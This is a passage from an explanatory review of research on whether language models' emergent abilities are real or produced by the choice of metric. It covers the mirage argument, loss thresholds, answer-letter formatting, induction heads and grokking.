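They first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then used a harsher metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Next, they trained transformers to classify handwritten characters and gave credit only if the network got every image in a sequence right. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with size, while accuracy on whole sequences jumped. A convolutional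 network, an older design for images, showed a similar jump when it had to classify up to five handwritten digits correctly at once, especially if they sampled only a few model sizes.

These experiments show that a harsh metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model, since a real change inside the network could produce the same curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that their paper should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot display any. They allow that other jumps may be real, for instance if the power law governing a model breaks at some scale. They also concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgement might have thresholds, though they knew of no studies on this.

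Schaeffer put the claim more strongly to Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage exists "only" because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Stanford HAI's article also says that people sometimes call sudden changes in these graphs sharp left turns, which is a misuse of Soares's term. A smooth curve for four-digit addition is relevant only to the part of his claim about whether abilities arrive suddenly.

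### Wei's reply

Wei, the 2022 catalogue's first author, accepted in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argued that they still matter. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help to test whether the model can add. Wei added that researchers design models to do well on benchmarks, so a benchmark should measure what people want from the model.

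Second, Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The falling losses in the 2022 catalogue had not helped anyone predict when the scores would rise. He contrasted OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 with other behaviours that were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

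Some critics attributed the jump to the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis. Wei replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the jump between about 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others said that every curve would be continuous with enough model sizes, since a model with 1,000,001 parameters would not be much better than one with 1,000,000. Wei thought this reasonable but beside the point, because extrapolating the flat part of the curve would still not predict the rise.

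His best counterexample is transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, one of the catalogue's eight main tasks, where the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. The mirage argument is about how a metric can distort a smoothly falling loss, so it does not apply here. The kink could still have an ordinary cause, such as several kinds of question improving at different scales, but exact-match scoring did not produce it.

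Wei's other counterexamples are weaker. He points to BIG-bench metrics that give some partial credit and still jump at the same scale. Berti and colleagues add modified arithmetic, chemical elements and French–English translation. Translation performance jumps when measured by BLEU, a common score for translations, but Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is a sharp metric. It multiplies together the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs, so a translation with no matching four-word run scores zero. A metric can therefore give partial credit and still turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score.

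### Measuring success rates of one in 100,000

Wei's challenge was to predict the jump in exact match from smaller models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took it up in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They agreed with Wei that a smoother metric does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about, so they kept the strict pass-or-fail criterion and measured pass rates at higher resolution.

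The method samples answers from a model until one or two are correct. If the model needs $K$ attempts to produce $r$ correct answers, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, the method could measure success rates near one in 100,000. It works only where random guessing would almost never succeed, so it can't be used with multiple-choice grade, the other metric behind most of the catalogue. A bad model would soon answer a four-option question correctly by luck.

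The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would perform. They fitted $e^{-cN^{-a}}$, where $a$ is positive. This is Schaeffer's formula with the length of the answer absorbed into $c$.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
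| Writing Python functions (HumanEval), second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Three of the four predictions are close, and the emoji forecast is about 19% too high. BIG-bench's organisers had presented the emoji task as a breakthrough. These models would all have scored about zero on it in an ordinary test, but their success rates were rising along a curve.

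However, the largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, so the prediction covers only a factor of 1.6 in size, or about 2.6 in compute. None of the success rates is above 6%, so the experiment tests only the early part of the curve, not the steep rise that drew attention to emergence.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which the formula fails. They tried eight tests of in-context learning with deliberately unnatural patterns, which a model could not have picked up from ordinary text. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, and the exponent seemed to increase with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answer even in 100,000 attempts, so there was no early part of the curve to fit.

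Their mathematics shows that combining several steps in one task cannot explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula at its own speed, the overall success rate at first benefits from the easy steps but later depends on the hardest one, so growth slows relative to the formula. Multiplying the steps' success rates together can still make a score look sudden. Another possible explanation is that a network contains more than one way of solving the task. A method that starts out worse but improves faster with scale will eventually take over, and the curve will bend upwards when it does.

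A model with two such methods fitted the data better than the single formula, but it has more parameters, and each task had only 20 questions. The researchers call their test of this hypothesis superficial. If the hypothesis is right, a curve fitted to small models can mislead even with unlimited resolution, because the method that matters at large scale barely affects small models' results.

Other work has answered Wei's challenge over a wider range. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a set of small models to predict a larger model's loss on a task, then converts that loss into accuracy, as Wei had asked. Its error on MMLU was 1.3% when the small models used 3.2% of the target model's compute, and about 12% when they used 0.1%. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method also forecasts when some abilities will appear. Wei said in 2023 that nobody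 had shown smooth substitute metrics to be predictive, which was reasonable then but no longer holds for well-studied benchmarks.

### Tasks that nobody can break into steps

Four-digit addition is an easy case because its parts are well known. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who writes on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts much of the mirage argument but doubts that it extends to tasks like reasoning. He compares emergence to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump increases continuously with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period.

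Barak argues that for many real tasks nobody knows the equivalent of the jump height a coach can measure, especially before anyone or anything has solved the task. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every important step is correct, and one mistake can throw off the rest. A researcher might be able to predict exactly the loss of a model trained with a given amount of compute and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

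Barak and his co-authors had studied a small version of this problem by training networks on the same kind of odd-or-even bit task that Michaud and colleagues used. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, so switching to a continuous metric would not have smoothed the curve. The weights on the relevant bits had progressed more gradually, but the researchers could find this only because they had designed the task and knew which bits mattered. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of what a model needs to invent a drug or run a company.

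### Which jumps survive in 2026

Recent surveys take a middle position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. As evidence that it doesn't explain the rest, they cite sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. They recommend checking any reported jump with continuous metrics, but consider it an open question which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

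Berti and colleagues name three cases of emergence that they think the choice of metric doesn't explain. In one study, jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam remained under two continuous metrics. In another, researchers trained many copies of the same model, and the results split into two groups that remained distinct under a continuous score. The third is the experiment with invented biographies.

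Much of the surviving evidence comes from changes during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, tracks continuous statistics of the text a small model produces as it trains, including word length, vocabulary and how unevenly words are distributed. Several of them change abruptly at the same point, which is hard to attribute to a test's pass mark. But these statistics describe the text, not the model's abilities, and the change, like grokking, happens within one run.

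Berti and colleagues also report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) criticise both sides, arguing that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. They say researchers must find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. No one has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list this way. By this standard, neither the original graphs nor the mirage argument settles whether GPT-3's arithmetic is emergent.

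### What this does to the threshold claim

Scores on exact match or multiple-choice grade would be expected to jump even if a model improves steadily, so a jump in them is evidence for a generality threshold only if it also appears in a continuous metric. Most of the 2022 catalogue has not passed that check, though phonetic transliteration and MMLU have.

Useful ability can still rise abruptly, because a real task may need every step right. If a job has 50 steps and an error in any of them ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 95% of the time. An employer who needs the finished job would see a useless system become a useful one, even if the error rate per step had fallen at a constant pace. Exact match then measures what the employer cares about,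 as it would for someone trying to make a weapon.

This calculation changes if a system can check its own work. If a system that errs on 10% of steps learns to catch and fix nine in ten of its errors, its effective reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success on the 50-step job rises from 0.5% to 61%. Such a skill would help with long tasks in every field at once, so it is one way a fairly modest change in a model could look like the arrival of general ability.

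Whether steady gains in reliability would produce a broad jump depends on how long the tasks are. A system with a loss of $\ell$ per step succeeds half the time on tasks of about $0.69/\ell$ steps, which is 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each halving of the loss doubles the length within reach, so if reliability improves steadily, short tasks should become possible before long ones. Because real tasks vary enormously in length, many fields would jump together only if their tasks happened to need about the same number of steps, or if reliability itself rose suddenly. A generality threshold would have to involve a sudden rise in reliability, which a continuous metric could in principle reveal.

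## Four benchmarks that leave chance level at the same loss

The abilities in Wei's 2022 catalogue look scattered when models are ordered by size or training compute, but line up better when they are ordered by pre-training loss. Xia and colleagues saw a hint of this with six hand-picked tasks and one family of models. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained their own models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and found four benchmarks that all left chance level at about the same loss. Of the pre-training results, this comes closest to the shared timing that a generality threshold should produce.

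### Models of different size and equal loss

Du and colleagues trained 31 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and on the same text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had at most 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

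The 12 benchmarks form six pairs, each with one English and one Chinese benchmark. The pairs cover general-knowledge questions, predicting what happens next in an everyday situation, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematical word problems.

On each benchmark, the scores of models of every size fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained on a lot of text scored about the same as a larger one trained on less when their losses were equal. On most benchmarks, plotting the scores against compute instead gave a separate curve for each model size. Published results for Pythia and Meta's LLaMA models also fit the single-curve pattern, except that the largest LLaMA scored lower early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

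Scores on eight of the benchmarks rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese version of GSM8K. The three main models scored at chance on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

### Emergence defined by loss

Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They rescale each score so that guessing counts as zero, and write it as a function of the loss $L$:

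$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the threshold, about 2.2 for the four benchmarks, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. The formula that Snell and colleagues used for forecasting is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. The definition does not require a sudden jump, since $f$ can start from zero and rise slowly.

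A loss threshold implies a size threshold. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would reach and $N_0$ is the size at which a model is one nat above it. Setting $L(N)$ equal to $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest model that can leave chance:

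$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

In the corrected Chinchilla fit, for example, training on 500 billion tokens of text gives an $L_\infty$ of 1.93, an $N_0$ of 52 million and an $\alpha$ of 0.348, so a model needs about 2.2 billion parameters to reach a threshold loss of 2.2. With unlimited text, $L_\infty$ falls to 1.82 and the required size to about 0.8 billion. This is why an ability can seem to need a huge model in one family and a much smaller one in another. Du and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, which they attribute to LLaMA's longer training and better-filtered text.

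By the same calculation, if the threshold had been 2.1, the model trained on 500 billion tokens would have needed about 8 billion parameters, nearly four times as many. Two benchmarks that leave chance level at a loss of "around 2.2" could therefore do so at scales that differ several-fold.

Loss also depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 is meaningful only for this set of models. Xia and colleagues found that performance on their six tasks started improving rapidly at a loss of about 2.1, but they used different models and text, so the similarity of the two numbers may be a coincidence.

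A loss threshold also does not explain why an ability appears. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal that memorizing and generalizing compete for a network's capacity, so a model with a lot to memorize starts to generalize late. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds both miss the point. He thinks the important question is how large numbers of simple units cooperate to produce an ability that none of them has. He offers no new measurements, so his view does not predict where an ability would appear.

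### The check with continuous metrics

Since exact scoring can turn steady progress into a jump, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for $n$ questions with four options each is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the model's probability for option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better.

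The Brier score was already improving before the loss reached 2.2, which looks like evidence of hidden progress. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. One that always answers A with complete confidence is right a quarter of the time and scores 1.5 on average. One that gives each option 25% on every question scores

$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

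A model can lower its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning that the four letters are equally common as answers. Du and colleagues therefore count a score as better than guessing only when it is below 0.75, and by that standard the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to the threshold. The probability they gave the correct option began to rise sharply at the same loss.

Du and colleagues use this argument against Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps on a few LaMDA tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's group divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, and the jumps were still there.

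The check covers the two exams but not the two sets of word problems. Du and colleagues scored the word problems by exact match on the final answer, so the models may have been getting more and more of the steps right long before the loss reached 2.2.

### Learning to answer with a letter

The most likely ordinary explanation for the exams is the answer format, because a small model may know an answer without being able to give its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the missing skill symbol binding, and treats a model as having it if its answer does not depend on the order of the options. Continuous metrics don't solve this problem. A model that cannot connect what it knows to the letters will spread its probability roughly evenly over A, B, C and D, and its Brier score will stay near 0.75 however much it has learned.

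Researchers can separate the two by leaving out the letters, measuring the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, and taking the most probable answer as its choice. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU with and without the letters.

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
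|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to their letters. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given word, which the 70-billion-parameter model passed. Lieberum and colleagues think that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, and that it is probably not hard for a network to learn.

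However, the format mainly explains the flat stretch and only part of the rise. The larger model still outscored the smaller one by 33 points when graded by answer text, compared with 42 when graded by letter.

The same pattern appears during the training of a single model. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Early on, its MMLU score was at chance when it was scored on choosing the answer's letter, but above chance when it was scored on the answer's text. After about 400 billion tokens the letter score began to rise, and it eventually overtook the text score, which levelled off. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested the skill of answering by letter separately in a later OLMo. They used questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow.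 What color is corn?" followed by four lettered colours. The model went from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while it still did badly on harder benchmarks.

Other models learn the format at very different times. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that a model using about a billion parameters at a time learned it after around one trillion tokens, and *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a small model that needed six trillion to beat chance on MMLU when answering by letter. A loss threshold would predict this, since small models need more text to reach the same loss. The threshold Du and colleagues found on the exams could therefore be just the loss at which their models learned to answer by letter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also links the jumps on MMLU to the format, based on experiments with retrained Qwen models.

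Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, improved from the start, even though it is also a multiple-choice exam with worked examples in the prompt. They think the difference is difficulty, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU and C-Eval require knowledge up to professional level. This is a good objection to the format explanation if they also scored RACE by letter. If they scored the text of its answers, the models would not have needed symbol binding, and the format explanation would predict the smooth curve. Rescoring their saved models on MMLU by answer text would settle which explanation is right.

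### Two kinds of test

The four benchmarks are also not fully independent. GSM8K-Chinese is a machine translation of GSM8K, corrected by people, so a model that can read both languages faces nearly the same problems twice. C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. The evidence for shared timing therefore comes from two kinds of test, exams and math word problems.

GSM8K has no answer letters, so they cannot explain why it stayed flat. All four benchmarks include worked examples in the prompt, but so do four of the eight that improved from the start, so a need to learn from those examples does not by itself explain the shared threshold. If scores rose on the exams only once models could do symbol binding, and on the word problems only once models could get enough steps right in a row, the agreement at a loss of 2.2 was a coincidence, though not a remarkable one. Two thresholds placed independently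 and at random within a range of one nat would land within 0.1 nats of each other 19% of the time.

Later experiments support the idea that loss is a good guide to when an ability appears, but not the idea that many abilities appear together. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Each ability appeared at the same loss in every size of model, but different abilities appeared at different losses, about 0.065 for one and just over 0.1 for another. (That experiment used a different kind of data, so these figures are not comparable with 2.2.)

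In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which models acquire abilities. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks over up to a trillion tokens of training. The models learned copying first, then manipulating strings of letters and extracting facts from a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps and more complex reasoning. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models usually learned tasks that chained two skills together after they had learned the skills themselves.

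The sequence is fairly predictable. GSM8K may have risen above chance level late because it combines several skills, such as working with numbers, planning and understanding the question. However, the tasks Liu and colleagues used were simple enough for small models, and the order was consistent only when they set a fixed pass mark for every task, not when they measured each task against the model's own best score.

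Even a real loss threshold may be inexact because of randomness in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability can appear at different points in the training of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, although larger models acquire abilities earlier on average. Such models should have almost the same loss at any given step, so an ability that appears early in one and late in another doesn't emerge at one exact loss. Du and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much their threshold of 2.2 would vary between runs.

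### How the case compares with the five signs

Shared timing is the strongest evidence for a generality threshold, but the eight other benchmarks count against one. If general ability had begun to improve faster at a loss of 2.2, scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge should have started rising faster there too. On all eight, scores rose almost linearly as loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. Correlations this strong are compatible with a slight bend but not a large one.

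With continuous metrics, the result holds only for the exams. It also doesn't test transfer, because most of the training text was web pages, books and scientific papers, which contain plenty of exam material and school mathematics. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a shared mechanism for choosing lettered answers. In an OLMo model trained to follow instructions, the choice of letter depended largely on one of its 32 layers, and mainly on a single attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The same layer mattered for the colour questions and for a much harder test of common sense. This mechanism helps with every exam subject, but it only picks the letter, and nobody has found a similar one that links the exams to the word problems.

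The rate of gain after the threshold also doesn't look like a takeoff. *ZGCM-1*, a 2026 report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives the model's MMLU scores at 54 points in pre-training. The average was 26% at the start, 48% at around one trillion tokens, 57% at around 2.5 trillion and 60% at the end, just over 4 trillion. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added less than 3 percentage points. Loss also falls more slowly late in training, so the gain per nat of loss reduction may not have declined, but a model that had crossed a generality threshold should have kept improving at the earlier, faster rate.

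Du and colleagues warn that larger scales are not guaranteed to bring new tipping points, and that the trends they measured may not apply to larger models. They give this warning partly because they worry that companies will waste compute looking for new emergent abilities.

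## Induction heads, a sudden change that helps many tasks

Induction heads form abruptly and continue patterns in a model's input. They are useful in almost any kind of text, unlike the mechanism for picking answer letters. They are the best-documented case of a single internal change that helps with many tasks at once, and a generality threshold would require such a change.

### How an induction head works

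Continuing a pattern takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a model has read "red 7 fish red" and has to predict the next token.

| Token | red | 7 | fish | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the token before it | none | red | 7 | fish |

The first head writes the records in the second row by copying into each position the identity of the token just before it. At the final "red", the second head, called the induction head, compares the current token with the records at earlier positions and finds a match at "7". It then copies "7" forward, which raises the model's probability for "7" as the next token. If the text continues with "7", the same two steps will favour "fish".

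A single layer is not enough, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), because the "7" and the second "red" share no information until the first head supplies it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random strings that appear nowhere in the training text, because it does not rely on a stored table of which words usually follow which.

### A bump in the loss curve

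Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers at Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Most had one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They saved copies of each model during training and tested every head on repeated random sequences, measuring how much of its attention went to the token an induction head should copy.

They also measured in-context learning, but in a broader sense than picking up a task from examples. Their score is how much easier it is for the model to predict a token late in a passage than near its start. If $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token, then

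$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The score was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose quickly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The rise came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, or 1 to 2% of the way through for large models. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues also give a range of 1 to 3 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models never formed them, and their scores stayed low.

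The change was large enough to see in the ordinary loss curve, as a short stretch where the loss fell more steeply than before or after. Most new abilities affect too few tokens to show up there, but copying affects many. In the training text for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could have predicted 31.7% of the tokens by copying from earlier in the same passage. Lowering the loss on that share of tokens by 0.3 nats would lower the average loss by about 0.1 nats, the same reduction that a model with a loss of 2 nats would get from doubling in size.

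The new mechanism also made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues followed individual tokens in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. During the change, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

It is less certain how abrupt the change was in the largest models. Olsson and colleagues saved only about 15 copies of each, with the number of training steps doubling from each copy to the next. The window is only one doubling wide, so it contains just one or two copies. The change is clearly sharp in the small models, which have 200 copies each.

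### Evidence that the heads cause the change

Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also ran interventions. In one, they altered the network so that a head could match on the token before the one it attends to, which normally requires the first head. One-layer models with this alteration went through the change, which ordinary one-layer models do not, and altered two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones.

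Olsson and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Ordinary transformers also have layers of neurons between the attention layers, and switching off a head can disturb these neurons even if the head has no role in the task. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate the evidence from small ordinary models as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that they account for most of it. They did not run the experiment on their large models, where their evidence is mainly correlational.

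*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a clean example in a small model trained to label items from examples. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in its input. Its loss then dropped suddenly to nearly zero, and its accuracy reached 99.99%, just as induction heads formed.

The case that induction heads help with many tasks comes from particular heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. All of them passed the test on repeated random tokens, but one also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where a month or a colour is followed by an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on which of these four types the line is. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with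 the 25% or so expected if attention were spread at random over four equally common types. Olsson and colleagues selected these examples, so they show what induction heads can do but not how often they do it.

Olsson and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the model may at that point learn to combine heads across layers in general. This would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms they did not test for. It would make little difference to the threshold debate, since one internal change would still cause many improvements.

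### What larger models do with examples

Once a model had gone through the change, its size hardly affected its in-context learning score. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both scored about 0.4 nats. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before there is much of a pattern to copy. The benefit of scale therefore came mostly from something other than better in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues caution that a 0.4-nat improvement is probably harder for a large model to achieve because its loss is already low at position 50, so larger models may have made some progress that the score does not show.

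Learning a task from a few examples, the ability behind much of the 2022 catalogue, depends mainly on heads other than induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output acts as a compact code for a task, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model could not tell what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

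Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 language tasks with some of the heads disabled. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, especially in bigger models. Disabling induction heads at first seemed to reduce it too, but some heads are of both types. When the researchers left the strongest function vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Olsson's score, however, fell more when they disabled induction heads than when they disabled function vector heads. Task accuracy and Olsson's score therefore measure different abilities, though both are called in-context learning.

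The two kinds of head also develop differently. Induction heads, which do simple copying, appeared at around step 1,000 of the Pythia models' 143,000 training steps and strengthened sharply. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks learned from examples, a more flexible ability than copying, started to rise at about the time the induction heads formed, but then climbed slowly.

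The sudden change may still have been necessary for the gradual one. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed the other way. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

Newer models still use induction heads for tasks that involve patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Developers can also build a copying ability into a model. *Copy-Paste Language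 Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters formed 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with a built-in copying component formed 4 and copied better.

### A forecast that leaves out model size

The point at which induction heads form does not depend on a model's size, according to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and added existing Pythia models of up to 7 billion. Developers train on many passages at once before each adjustment of the weights, and the timing depended on the number of passages, $B$, and the number of tokens in each, $C$. The heads begin to form after about

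$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

tokens. For passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens if the model reads 16 passages per adjustment and about 410 million if it reads 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, the third factor they tested, made no significant difference. Repeating some of the runs with other random seeds gave similar timings.

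Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token repeats one from earlier in the passage, and how often the repeat is followed by the same token as before. Heads formed only when the two were high enough in combination. By their fitted boundary, the same token must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Because this threshold is in the training data, a developer could not cross it just by making a model bigger.

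The same work also gives evidence that the choice of metric does not create the jump. The researchers tracked three measures that give graded credit: the share of a head's attention on the right token, the head's direct effect on the prediction, and the right token's rank among all 50,257 tokens. All three changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy, which counts only a correct first choice, jumped slightly later. Induction heads therefore form suddenly even when measured with graded metrics, which has not been shown for most of the abilities in the 2022 catalogue.

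### Grokking and its hidden progress

Grokking, the other well-known example of a sudden change during training, turned out to involve gradual changes inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because the sum, 126, wraps around after 113. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

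Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network did the sum. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To score a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$, it adds up terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For the right answer, $a + b - c$ is a whole number of turns, so every term is 1. For wrong answers the terms partly cancel. With equal weights, 13 would score 5 as the answer to 55 + 71, and 14 would score about −2. When the researchers removed these five components, the network fell to chance. When they removed everything else, it got slightly better.

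Knowing this, they could measure two losses in copies of the network saved during training. The loss with only the five components left in shows how good the general method is by itself, and the loss with the five removed shows how well the network manages without that method. Both had been changing steadily well before accuracy jumped. The network first memorized its training pairs, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorized answers. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorized answers. Accuracy jumped in this last phase, after the network had already learned the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the memorized answers drowned out the correct ones.

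This result supports both sides. Progress was gradual, so a jump in test scores need not mean that anything sudden happened inside the network. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could look for five frequencies in a half-trained network because they had already found them in the finished one. Someone watching the first run would have seen perfect scores on the training pairs, poor scores on everything else, and no sign that the poor scores would improve. Ruthenis expects a core of general intelligence to form in this way.

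Grokking is probably a poor model for pre-training, though. It requires a network to see the same small set of problems thousands of times, and Nanda and colleagues found that it does not happen without regularization such as weight decay. The models Olsson and colleagues trained never saw the same text twice, so they had much less chance to memorize first and generalize later.

### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

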